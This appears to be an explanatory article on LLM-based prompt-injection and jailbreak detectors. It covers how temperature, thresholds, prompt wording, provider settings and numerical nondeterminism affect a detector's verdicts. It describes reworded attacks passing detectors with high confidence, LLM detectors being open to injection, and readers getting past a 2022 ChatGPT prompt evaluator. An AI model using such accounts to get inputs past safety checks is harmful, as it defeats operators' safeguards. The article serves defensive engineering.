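# Deterministic settings in LLM-based classifiers and their value against adaptive attackers

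## LLM classifiers, temperature and what "deterministic" means

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes a text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. Companies that build chatbots and assistants on LLMs often put a second model in front, called a detector, used only to decide whether an incoming text is safe to pass on. Its decision to block or allow an input is its verdict. Operators worry most about prompt injections and jailbreaks. A prompt injection is text that someone places in a model's input to make it follow instructions its operator did not give, such as a line hidden in an email that an assistant has to summarise. A jailbreak is a request worded to make a model produce what its developers trained it to refuse.

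Operators want a detector to give the same text the same verdict every time, so they usually set a number called the temperature to zero and freeze the detector's instructions. People then call the detector deterministic and can easily come to think of it as secure. Whether that conclusion is sound depends on what "deterministic" means, and people use the word for at least four different things.

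### From a text to a verdict

The operator writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes every input and specifies what counts as unsafe and what form the answer must take. Software then appends the text to be judged and splits the whole into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's layers turn the tokens into a list of numbers, h, that summarizes all the text so far. For each token in its vocabulary, the model takes the dot product of h and a stored list w, then adds a learned constant b, to get the token's raw score, z = w·h + b. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, works through this calculation with small numbers.

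If the instructions ask for "safe" or "unsafe", the verdict depends on the scores of those two words and the rule for picking a token. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the computation gives the same scores when the model, the tokens and the numerical conditions are the same. Randomness enters only when the software draws a token according to its probability.

### Three forms of detector

The easiest detector to set up is a general chat model that the operator asks for a yes or no. It needs no training, but its results depend heavily on the wording of the question. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a comparison of classifiers for malicious prompts, tested four versions of the instructions for one such model on 10,054 prompts, some harmless and some carrying indirect injections (those that arrive inside a document or a tool's output). The versions caught between 11% and 93% of the injections. The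 version that caught 93% also blocked 18.9% of the harmless prompts, while the one that caught 11% blocked 1.4%, so the first caught more partly because it was stricter overall.

A general model can also write out its reasoning before it answers. The final scores then depend on the reasoning as well as the input, and the verdict, which would otherwise be a single choice between two words, becomes the last of perhaps several hundred word choices. It is unclear whether the reasoning helps. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) compared a single LLM judge with a courtroom arrangement in which one model argues that the input is an injection, another argues that it is harmless, and a third decides. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, the single judge caught 95.7% of a sample of injections from an email-attack contest, while the courtroom caught 73.8%. The courtroom did better on harmless prompts that contain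 suspicious-looking words, letting 73.6% through compared with the single judge's 58.5%. With a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, detection of the contest emails fell from 59.8% with the single judge to 14.9% with the courtroom. Phi-4-mini, the smallest of the three models, was the only one that caught more injections with the courtroom than with the single judge.

This compared two kinds of reasoning, since the single judge also wrote an analysis. However, Wu and Maslowski noticed that it often seemed to reach its answer in the opening sentences. All three models were small enough to run on a local computer, and larger ones may well behave differently.

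A guard model is a language model trained further for this one task. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Every request to Llama Guard contains a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, a note on whether to judge the user's side or the assistant's, and the required output format. The output begins with a single token, "safe" or "unsafe", and a second line lists any violated categories. Because the first token gives the whole decision, its probability can serve as a score. Google's guard model, introduced in *ShieldGemma* (2024), uses "Yes" and "No" in the same way and is instructed to answer before giving its reasoning.

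An encoder is a much smaller network that generates no text. It reads the input and outputs one number for each of a few fixed labels. Meta's Prompt Guard, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has 86 million parameters, about an eightieth as many as Llama Guard. Its successor PromptGuard 2, part of the toolkit in *LlamaFirewall* (2025), also comes in a 22-million-parameter version. Encoders are attractive because they are fast. Wu and Maslowski cite about 0.02 seconds per input for a commercial classifier with 395 million parameters, while an LLM judge on a local machine can take several seconds. An encoder doesn't sample tokens, so it has no sampling temperature to set to zero. It already works the way operators hope an LLM will at temperature zero, which makes it a useful test of what that setting can achieve.

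### What temperature does

Temperature, T, divides the token scores before the software converts them into probabilities. The probability of a token with score z is exp(z/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. A low T exaggerates the differences between scores and a high T shrinks them. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, with four tokens scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, the top token has a probability of 0.453 at T = 2, 0.637 at T = 1 and 0.869 at T = 0.5.

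For a detector only two tokens count. Call the score of "unsafe" minus the score of "safe" the margin. Dropping every other token from the sum and dividing top and bottom by the "unsafe" term leaves

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin/T))

*ShieldGemma* gives the same formula with an extra smoothing constant, which its developers set to zero, along with T = 1, for their reported results. Some values show how it behaves:

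| Margin | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 | Likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.818 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 1.000 | unsafe |
| 0.1 | 0.512 | 0.525 | 0.550 | 0.731 | unsafe |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | tie |
| −2 | 0.269 | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0.000 | safe |

As T approaches zero, margin/T grows without limit in magnitude, so P(unsafe) approaches 1 if the margin is positive and 0 if it is negative. If the margin is exactly zero, P(unsafe) stays at one half. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. Software that accepts this setting usually switches to greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Hydari and Iqbal note that greedy decoding typically breaks an exact tie by picking the tied token that comes first in the vocabulary, so even a tie has a fixed outcome.

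Temperature doesn't change the sign of the margin, only how reliably the verdict follows it. If the input in the bottom row is harmful, the wrong verdict is more likely at every temperature, and lowering T makes the error more consistent. A detector that samples at T = 1 would still block this input in about 12% of runs, while a greedy detector would never block it.

Researchers sometimes use "deterministic" loosely. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025), a study of why models flag harmless comments, reports using a temperature of 0 for most models and 0.1 for Llama models "to ensure deterministic responses". In clear cases, 0.1 gives practically the same results as 0, but in a close case, such as the one with a margin of 0.1 in the table, about one run in four would still return the other label.

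### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

An operator who can see P(unsafe) does not need to sample a token. They can block whenever P(unsafe) exceeds a chosen threshold, which involves no randomness at any temperature. This is equivalent to blocking when the margin exceeds T × ln(threshold / (1 − threshold)). A threshold of 0.5 puts the cutoff at a margin of zero, which gives the same verdict as greedy decoding. At T = 1, a threshold of 0.1 lowers the cutoff to about −2.2, so the input in the bottom row, which greedy decoding lets through, is blocked. An operator who uses greedy decoding is therefore using a threshold of 0.5, perhaps without realizing it.

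Lowering a detector's threshold reduces false negatives (harmful inputs that it allows) but increases false positives (harmless inputs that it blocks). Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, argue that evaluations neglect false positives, even though a blocked request never reaches the main model and the user gets no answer from it.

One of Shire and Kim's detectors had an F1 above 0.98 on test data resembling its training data. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine, and 1 is perfect. The same detector blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects, drawn from public collections. Shire and Kim then tried every threshold from 0 to 1 on the detectors they had trained themselves. No detector reached an F1 of 0.95 at any threshold that blocked at most 10% of those harmless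 prompts. They had picked the prompts to provoke false alarms, so the figures don't estimate the false-alarm rate in practice. The results do show a limit of adjusting thresholds, because no threshold can separate harmless texts from harmful ones if the detector ranks the harmless texts higher.

### Four properties under one word

When someone calls a detector deterministic, they may have any of these in mind:

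- Repeatability: the same input gets the same verdict each time.
- Stability across machines: the verdict stays the same after a change of hardware or of server load.
- Stability under paraphrase: the verdict stays the same when someone rewords the input harmlessly, without changing what it means.
- Robustness: harmful inputs are still blocked when someone chooses their wording to get them allowed.

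Greedy decoding is meant to make output repeatable, and removing the random draw mostly achieves this. It does less to keep output stable across machines. A server handles many requests together, and Hydari and Iqbal point out that the mix of requests can change the scores slightly, enough to flip a near tie even at temperature zero.

Stability under paraphrase is a separate property, because a reworded text is a different string of tokens with its own margin, and no temperature setting brings the two margins closer together. Robustness is a stricter requirement, because a test of paraphrase stability can average over many rewordings, but an attacker needs only one that works. Robustness also requires the verdict to be correct, while the other properties require only that it stay the same.

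A detector that allows every input gives perfectly repeatable verdicts, on any machine and under any paraphrase, but it stops nothing. For a more realistic case, suppose a blunt harmful request has a margin of 3 and a reworded version of it has a margin of −2. If each is run a thousand times with greedy decoding, the detector blocks the first every time and allows the second every time.

Real detectors fail in much this way. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three released encoders, one from ProtectAI and two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. He set each detector's threshold to block 1% of the harmless prompts in a clean test set, then kept that threshold while testing other kinds of attack. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. He also measured how confidently each detector classified the missed attacks as safe,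 by averaging one minus the attack probability over all the misses. This average was always between 0.99 and 1.00, so a slightly lower threshold would not have caught them. An LLM that Biswas tried as a judge was also poor at detecting injections that redirect a model's behaviour without containing anything harmful in themselves. The encoders involve no sampling, so randomness cannot explain their misses.

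Wu and Maslowski set the temperature to zero "for reproducibility and optimal classification", which are two separate aims. Choosing the more likely verdict does produce the fewest mistakes on average if the model's probabilities are accurate and both kinds of error are equally bad. But an attacker looks for inputs on which the probabilities are wrong, so this argument for the second aim doesn't apply to hostile wording.

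Ordinary detection rates also don't measure robustness. Shire and Kim studied only an attacker who gets no feedback from the detector and never adjusts, and Wu and Maslowski also used a fixed set of attacks. An adaptive attacker, who knows or learns about the defence and changes the input accordingly, is a harder test. LLM-based detectors have a further weakness against such attackers because they follow instructions themselves. Inan and colleagues warned in 2023 that prompt injection might alter or bypass Llama Guard.

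### The prompt evaluator of December 2022

On 6 December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman (2022) proposed using a second, separate LLM to vet each prompt. Their post on the forum LessWrong, *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking*, describes how they tried this with ChatGPT as the evaluator. They told it to play Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk known for being suspicious, and warned it that hackers were writing some of the prompts. It had to answer yes or no and then explain. A "no" would return an error message to the user, and a "yes" would send the prompt on.

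This eliminated jailbreaking in their own tests. They still gave a 95% chance that someone would break this exact version within a week, and a 70% chance that variants would be useful even so for AI short of superintelligence.

In the comments, Beth Barnes and other readers posted inputs that got past the evaluator. Gorman replied that the verdict on Barnes's first input looked correct, since ChatGPT produced nothing dangerous when given the same text. Barnes then posted another that passed the evaluator and drew harmful text from a raw GPT model, which Armstrong welcomed ("Excellent").

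The evaluator also rejected harmless requests. A reader called Unnamed tried four, each in a fresh session, and it turned down all of them. Its verdicts weren't repeatable either. Another reader, SarahNibs, resubmitted a prompt that Armstrong and Gorman had reported as allowed, and the evaluator rejected it all three times.

Some of the comments anticipated later designs. Robert Miles asked why the verdict came before the reasoning, when a model would probably do better to think first, and Armstrong agreed to change the order. A reader named Anon User suggested skipping the explanation and comparing the model's probability for the first word with a safety threshold. A year later, Llama Guard's output format suited this method. Julian Bradshaw asked the model to state its confidence as a percentage, and the answers varied from 90% "no" to 100% "yes" between attempts. A confidence figure that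 the model writes out is generated text and varies as such, so it shouldn't be mistaken for the probability of the first word.

Vladimir Nesov objected to the evaluator's design because it received its operator's instructions and the untrusted text through the same channel. He compared this to the flaws that let attackers insert database commands through web forms. Armstrong and Gorman thought the proper fix would be to retrain the model to keep the two apart. In the meantime, they suggested marking off the text being judged with a random string of characters, new for each test. Barnes agreed with the aim of separating the two, but doubted that random strings would work reliably on long inputs with the models of the time.

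## Fixing the temperature, the system prompt and everything else that shapes the verdict

Armstrong and Gorman ran their evaluator on ChatGPT, where they couldn't set the temperature or choose a model version. When a reader got a different verdict from theirs, nobody could tell which of several possible causes was responsible. Operators who use a model through an API or run one on their own machines have much more control. But temperature is only one of eleven settings that can change a verdict, and fixing it does little good if another changes.

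### The settings in order

This list follows a text on its way through the detector.

1. Model snapshot: the exact set of weights. Providers often sell a model both under a fixed name and under an alias, which they can point at newer weights. OpenAI's *Changelog* records three updates to the alias "chat-latest" between August and November 2026. Behaviour can also change under a fixed name. On 25 September OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encode images, and it advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.
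2. System prompt: the operator's instructions, down to the last space and line break, because those are tokens too.
3. Chat template: the markers that software puts around the system prompt and the input to show where each begins and ends. Someone who runs a downloaded model chooses the template, and a library upgrade can alter it. A provider applies its own template on its servers, usually out of the customer's sight.
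4. Examples and their order. Many operators include a few labelled inputs in the prompt to show what counts as unsafe. Swapping two of them produces a different string of tokens, even though the content is the same.
5. Input truncation. Every model has a maximum length, and software has to cut or split anything longer. A detector that receives only the first 512 tokens of a 2,000-token email gives a perfectly repeatable verdict on about a quarter of it.
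6. Temperature: zero means greedy decoding.
7. Top-p: the software keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to p, and discards the rest before it draws. (Top-k is similar, but keeps a fixed number of tokens.) In OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for its chat interface, the company recommends changing temperature or top-p but not both.
8. Seed: the starting value of the random number generator. The same seed produces the same sequence of "random" draws.
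9. Reasoning effort: how much the model writes for itself before it answers. Defaults differ between models. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request that leaves the setting out runs at medium effort on that model, while on Claude Opus 5 it ran at high. Opus 5.5 also tends to think more than Opus 5 at the same effort level, so copying the old value across doesn't restore the old behaviour.
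10. Output format. A schema can restrict the answer to two labels, in which case the software gives every other token a probability of zero. This makes the answer easy to process but can hide a problem. Suppose the model would have begun a refusal with probability 0.90, "safe" with 0.06 and "unsafe" with 0.04. The schema turns this into a 60% chance of "safe".
11. Parsing rule: the code that turns the model's answer into block or allow. A search for the letters "safe" also finds them in "unsafe", so even this step can go wrong.

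The parsing rule also has to cover answers that contain neither label. For example, Opus 5.5 has safety classifiers that can decline a request, which Anthropic reports as a successful response with the stop reason "refusal". A detector may well encounter these refusals because it examines suspicious text. Customers can have the system retry automatically on another model, but the verdict then comes from different weights, so the first setting on the list is no longer fixed.

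### A close call at different temperatures

Suppose an input has a margin of 0.4, so the detector leans slightly towards "unsafe". The probability that one of two independent runs blocks it and the other allows it is 2 × P(unsafe) × (1 − P(unsafe)).

| Temperature | P(unsafe) | Runs per 1,000 that allow the input | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 401 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 310 | 0.43 |
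| 0.2 | 0.88 | 119 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At T = 1 the two runs disagree almost half the time. Halving the temperature barely reduces this, and even at 0.2 they disagree about one time in five. An input with a margin of 4, however, has a disagreement rate of only 0.035 at T = 1. Lowering the temperature therefore helps mostly on close calls.

Top-p can have the same effect as greedy decoding. At T = 1, "unsafe" has a probability of 0.60 for this input, so a top-p of 0.5 leaves only that token to sample and fixes the verdict. A top-p of 0.9 keeps both labels and changes nothing. A very small top-p leaves a single token for any input.

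A fixed seed makes the draw repeatable but doesn't guarantee that the detector returns the likelier label. A simple sampler draws a number u between 0 and 1 and returns "unsafe" if u is below P(unsafe). With a fixed seed, u is the same for the first token of every request. If the seed gives u = 0.3, the detector always blocks the input in the table at T = 1. If it gives u = 0.7, the detector always allows that input and every other input whose P(unsafe) is below 0.7, so the operator has in effect set a threshold of 0.7 without choosing it.

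### Sampling a verdict or reading the probability

It is better to choose the threshold deliberately, which requires access to the probabilities. For models that support it, OpenAI's chat API can return the log probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. At T = 1, the margin is the log probability of "unsafe" minus that of "safe", because the two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. If the model spreads a label over several tokens, such as "unsafe" and "Unsafe", the operator has to add their probabilities first.

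The input with a margin of 0.4 has a 0.60 probability of "unsafe", so a threshold of 0.5 always blocks it and a threshold of 0.7 always allows it. The operator can also see from the probability that this was a close call and send it to a human reviewer. A single sampled verdict doesn't reveal that, and neither does a greedy one, which is "unsafe" whether the margin is 0.4 or 4. Estimating the probability from sampled verdicts would take about 100 runs to get a standard error of 0.05.

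Some interfaces let an operator move the cutoff without seeing any probabilities. OpenAI's chat interface accepts a "logit bias", a number that it adds to the score of a chosen token before sampling. Under greedy decoding, adding 2.2 to the score of "unsafe" blocks every input with a margin above −2.2, which is the same as a threshold of 0.1.

All of this assumes that the verdict comes first. If the model writes out its reasoning, r, before answering, the margin depends on what it wrote, and the overall probability is an average over every text it might have written:

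P(unsafe) = Σ P(r) × P(unsafe | r), summed over all r

For some input, 70% of the possible reasoning texts might lead to a margin of 3 and the other 30% to a margin of −3. An operator would see a final-label probability of either 0.95 or 0.05, both of which look decisive. Yet two runs would give opposite verdicts 42% of the time. A threshold on the last token can't fix this, because the randomness comes from the reasoning before it.

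Greedy decoding removes the random draws from the reasoning as well. But the way servers batch requests causes tiny numerical differences between runs. A text of several hundred tokens contains many close choices, and a different result in just one of them can change the rest of the argument. Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* warns that requests with a higher limit on output length are generally less deterministic, even with a fixed seed. This is a reason to give the label first, as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma do.

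### How a changing prompt undoes the freeze

Operators often freeze the wording of a system prompt but leave placeholders for software to fill. The inserted values become part of the text that the model scores, so changing one can change the margin.

A date in the prompt is the easiest case to overlook. It slightly changes the text the detector scores each day, so an input with a margin close to zero may get a different verdict on Tuesday than on Monday. Some platforms can also supply the time themselves. In October 2026, OpenAI added an experimental option to its Agents API that gives the model periodic reminders of the current time, though it is off by default.

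Retrieved passages cause larger changes. Some detectors look up similar past attacks, or the relevant part of a policy, and add them to the prompt. After someone updates the database, the same input can bring in different passages, or the same passages in a different order. Conversation history has a similar effect, because a message sent as the fifth turn of a chat reaches the detector along with the earlier turns.

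A random delimiter, like the one Armstrong and Gorman suggested, prevents an attacker from imitating the boundary it marks, but it also makes the prompt different on every run, even at temperature zero. An operator can avoid this by computing the delimiter from the input with a keyed hash, a function that turns a text and a secret key into a short code. The same input then always gets the same delimiter, and someone without the key can't predict it.

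A plain, unkeyed hash is also a good way to check that the prompt hasn't changed. If the operator stores a hash of the complete prompt with every verdict, two runs that were supposed to be identical should have the same hash, and a mismatch means that something in the prompt changed.

### What a frozen prompt fixes

A model and a frozen system prompt together define one function, which takes a text and returns a margin. Freezing the prompt keeps that function the same from day to day, but doesn't make it a good one. Changing a few words of the prompt produces a different function, and the margin will change sign for some inputs. The four prompt versions in *When Benchmarks Lie*, which had very different detection rates, were an extreme case. Several measurements from 2026 show the effect of smaller edits.

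*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for LLM content moderators, tested four models with an original prompt, a paraphrase, and a version that replaced the answer letters with "flag" and "do not flag". Each cell below gives the false-alarm rate and then the miss rate. XSTest is a set of prompts built to expose excessive caution, and Ethics contains everyday moral scenarios.

| Model and test set | Original | Paraphrase | Letters exchanged |
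|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest | 97% / 0% | 49% / 1% | 33% / 3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, XSTest | 21% / 0% | 24% / 0% | 16% / 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, XSTest | 34% / 0% | 35% / 0% | 14% / 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Ethics | 26% / 6% | 30% / 6% | 4% / 46% |

The paraphrase cut Llama's false alarm rate from 97% to 49% and hardly affected the other two models. At least 48 in every 100 harmless prompts must have changed verdict for Llama, and possibly more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the rate. Swapping the letters did more damage to Gemma, which went from mostly raising false alarms on the moral scenarios to missing nearly half of the cases it should have flagged. The letters carry no meaning, so a difference of policy can't explain the change. These are small models from 2024, and newer ones may be steadier.

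*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) studied a related task, in which a judge model decides whether another model's response is harmful. Across twelve wordings of the judge's prompt, the share of responses that a single judge labelled harmful varied by up to 24.2 percentage points. That is the difference between the wordings with the highest and lowest shares, so changing one sentence would probably have a smaller effect.

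In comparisons like these, ordinary run-to-run variation can also look like an effect of the wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) avoids this by measuring how often each judge agrees with itself on a repeated prompt and how much that agreement drops when the wording changes. Across 880 items and 25 judges, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on one where the judge picks a grade on an ordinal scale and by at most 0.057 on each of the others. The effect therefore seems real but modest for a typical judge and a typical rewording, though some models do far worse.

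*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a larger effect for judges that choose the better of two answers. Switching between two prompts changed the majority choice in 5 of 20 cases. However, the test had only ten questions and two judges. One of the prompts also asked for step-by-step work, so the result may reflect reasoning as much as wording.

A model that is sensitive to irrelevant changes in its prompt may still respond poorly to deliberate ones. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that when the prompt's definition of "safe" was changed, judges changed their verdicts much more readily if the prompt presented the task as ordinary classification than if it presented it as a safety evaluation. An operator who edits the prompt to introduce a new policy may therefore get less change than intended, while an edit meant only to tidy the wording could change verdicts unintentionally.

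Thresholds depend on the wording too. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) asked vision-language models the same question in 15 different wordings and compared their probabilities for "unsafe". Averaging the 15 probabilities gave better results than a constant guess (the share of unsafe images in the training data) for six of seven models on one benchmark, but for only two of the seven on another. An operator who edits the prompt should therefore choose the threshold again, using labelled examples that resemble the detector's real inputs.

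### What providers allow now

Temperature zero used to be available almost everywhere. On several of the newest commercial models it no longer is.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* confirms that Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, and later models, including Opus 4.8, reject any request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. The request gets a 400 error, the standard code for an invalid request. Anthropic then removed all three parameters from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, and it advises customers to leave them out and steer the model through the prompt. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 are older than the restriction and still active, so an operator can still use temperature zero on them through an earlier API version. Anthropic will eventually retire these models too, and it promises only 60 days' notice before retiring a public model.

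This change can break a working detector. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the client libraries it published on 21 October use the new API version by default. An operator who upgrades the library but keeps "temperature = 0" in the code may get errors instead of verdicts. If the surrounding software treats an error as permission to continue, every input gets through.

Some secondary reports describe the newer Claude models as ignoring the parameters, which can be true when requests go through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to many companies' models. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, it silently drops the three settings for Opus 4.7, so the request succeeds but the settings have no effect. For someone who needs repeatable verdicts, this is worse than an error because the code still appears to set the temperature to zero.

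Reasoning is also becoming harder to turn off. Opus 5.5 always reasons before it answers. It rejects forced tool use, a common way to make a model reply in a fixed format, though Anthropic offers structured outputs as a replacement. Structured outputs keep the format constant but don't make the choice of label any less variable.

OpenAI imposed similar limits on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model accepts no custom temperature or top-p, returns no log probabilities and has no setting for zero reasoning. An operator therefore can't use greedy decoding or apply a threshold to the label's probability. Support for these features varies between OpenAI's models, so each one needs checking. In October, OpenAI launched a Decisions API, which runs on the smaller GPT-6 Luna and returns typed answers to as many as 400 questions per request. OpenAI advertises it for speed and doesn't promise repeatability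 in its announcements, though the API seems well suited to detectors.

The seed was OpenAI's main attempt at repeatable output. The company introduced it in November 2023 together with the system fingerprint, a code in each response that identifies the server configuration. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) predicted that outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the other settings and the fingerprint all matched. But in a demonstration on the same page, five requests for a short news item about Mars, at temperature zero and with the same seed and fingerprint, produced four different texts. Most of the texts began identically and diverged towards the end, so a one-word verdict would probably have varied less.

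As of May 2026, OpenAI still labelled the seed a beta feature and did not guarantee determinism. A user on the company's forum, in a thread called *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, wrote that the newer Responses API has no seed and that the chat interface marks it as deprecated. OpenAI's reference from May doesn't confirm the second claim, but it does steer new projects towards the Responses API. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, describes some variation as "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match. The fingerprint is still worth recording with each verdict because a new value means the servers have changed, although an unchanged one doesn't guarantee that the next answer will be the same.

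### Open-weight models and stored verdicts

Operators who can't get the settings they need from a provider can run an open-weight guard model, such as Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, whose weights anyone can download. They then control the snapshot, the template and the truncation, can read every token's score, and can keep using the same weights after the developer moves to a newer model. But they have to supply the hardware and decide for themselves when the model is too old for current attacks, and they still have to deal with numerical differences between runs.

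The other option works with any model, including one that always samples. The operator stores each verdict and reuses it when the same input comes back:

1. Build the complete prompt and add a record of everything else that affects the verdict, such as the model name, effort level, threshold and parsing rule.
2. Compute a hash of the result and look it up in a table.
3. If the table has an entry, return the stored verdict without running the model.
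4. If it doesn't, run the model, store the verdict under that hash and return it.

If the hash includes the settings, changing any setting stops the system from reusing old verdicts. Anything that varies without affecting what the operator wants judged, such as a timestamp, has to stay out of the prompt, or the same input will never match its stored entry. All the servers need to share one table, and the software should make a second identical request wait while the first is still running. Otherwise the model could run twice on the same input and return different verdicts.

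Prompt caching, which OpenAI and Anthropic offer to reduce the cost of repeated input, only saves the work of processing the prompt. The model still generates a new answer each time, so caching doesn't guarantee the same verdict.

A stored verdict repeats exactly as long as its entry exists, but it preserves whatever the model returned first. If the input with a margin of 0.4 is harmful and the detector samples at T = 1, there is a 40% chance that the first verdict is "allow". If it is, everyone who submits the same text afterwards also gets through. A reviewer who notices the mistake can correct the entry by hand, which is easier than retraining a model. The correction applies only to that exact text, because adding even a space changes the hash and sends the input back to the model for a new verdict.

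## Why verdicts still change at temperature zero, and how to stop it

A classifier can give different verdicts on the same text even when the weights, the prompt and every sampling setting are fixed, because the token scores can shift slightly from run to run.

### Rounding and the order of a sum

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits plus an exponent for the size. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1000 + 4 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, 1000 + 8 gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. The two results differ even though every step was rounded correctly.

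LLMs usually run in BF16, a 16-bit format precise to between two and three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078, while adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives exactly 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps, both orders give the same result. A token score is the result of a long chain of sums, many with thousands of terms, so such differences can arise in many places.

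### How other people's traffic changes the order

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues that the usual explanation for the changing order is mostly wrong. That explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working in parallel, and their results are added in whatever order they finish. He multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got results identical to the last bit, even though the cores were working in parallel.

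The order in which cores finish matters only when they add their results to a shared total as they finish, an operation known as an atomic add. According to He, the calculation that turns tokens into scores in an LLM usually contains no atomic adds, because programmers have found efficient ways to split up a sum and still combine the parts in a fixed order. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would therefore return the same numbers.

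The trouble is that no user controls the whole set:

1. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, because processing them together is cheaper.
2. Each operation runs as a kernel, a small GPU program. In a large batch, the kernel can give each sum to one core, which adds it from start to finish. In a small batch this would leave cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and combine the parts afterwards.
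3. A split sum adds the same numbers in a different order, so it may round differently.
4. The scores for one request therefore depend slightly on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server.

The server lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's numerical result does not depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. No text from other users' requests leaks into the request. He adds that servers running on CPUs have the same problem as those running on GPUs.

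One of the passages he quotes as an example of the mistaken explanation comes from Yuan and colleagues. The disagreement barely affects their measurements, because they changed the batch size and the hardware, which would alter the order of the sums under either explanation.

Scores can also depend on how the server divides up a single request. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that a server may process a long input all at once or in chunks, and may reuse work it has already done on the beginning of a prompt. This reuse matters especially for a detector, because every request starts with the same system prompt. The first request after a restart computes everything, and later ones take the system prompt's part from a cache. With Llama 3.1 8B on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving LLMs, the scores with and without a cached beginning matched exactly in only 3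 of 14 comparisons at the default settings. Processing one request at a time therefore doesn't guarantee identical scores.

### How much the output changes

To see the effect on whole texts, Horace He gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. He got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When he switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

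Yuan and colleagues studied the effect of hardware as well as batch size in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS). They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 or 32). The table gives their results on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. Each spread is a standard deviation across the 12 configurations. For length, it is averaged over the problems.

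| Model | Writes long reasoning | Spread in accuracy, BF16 | Spread in accuracy, FP32 | Spread in length, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | yes | 9.15 points | 0 | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | yes | 4.60 points | 0 | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | no | 1.71 points | 0 | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | no | 1.92 points | 0 | 119 tokens |

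The accuracy figures look worse than they are, because AIME has only 30 problems and a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger set, the spread for the first model was 1.04 points. But the text of more than 90% of that model's MATH500 answers differed between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

One of their examples shows how small a difference can change the output. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In another, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so it wrote "have". These probabilities imply that the score for "know" was about 0.125 higher than the score for "have" in the first run and practically equal to it in the second. If the scores lie between 16 and 32, 0.125 is the smallest nonzero difference possible in BF16, because the format can only represent multiples of 0.125 in that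 range.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models, including Qwen3-235B, are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest routing scores. Other people's requests might also influence which experts a token gets.

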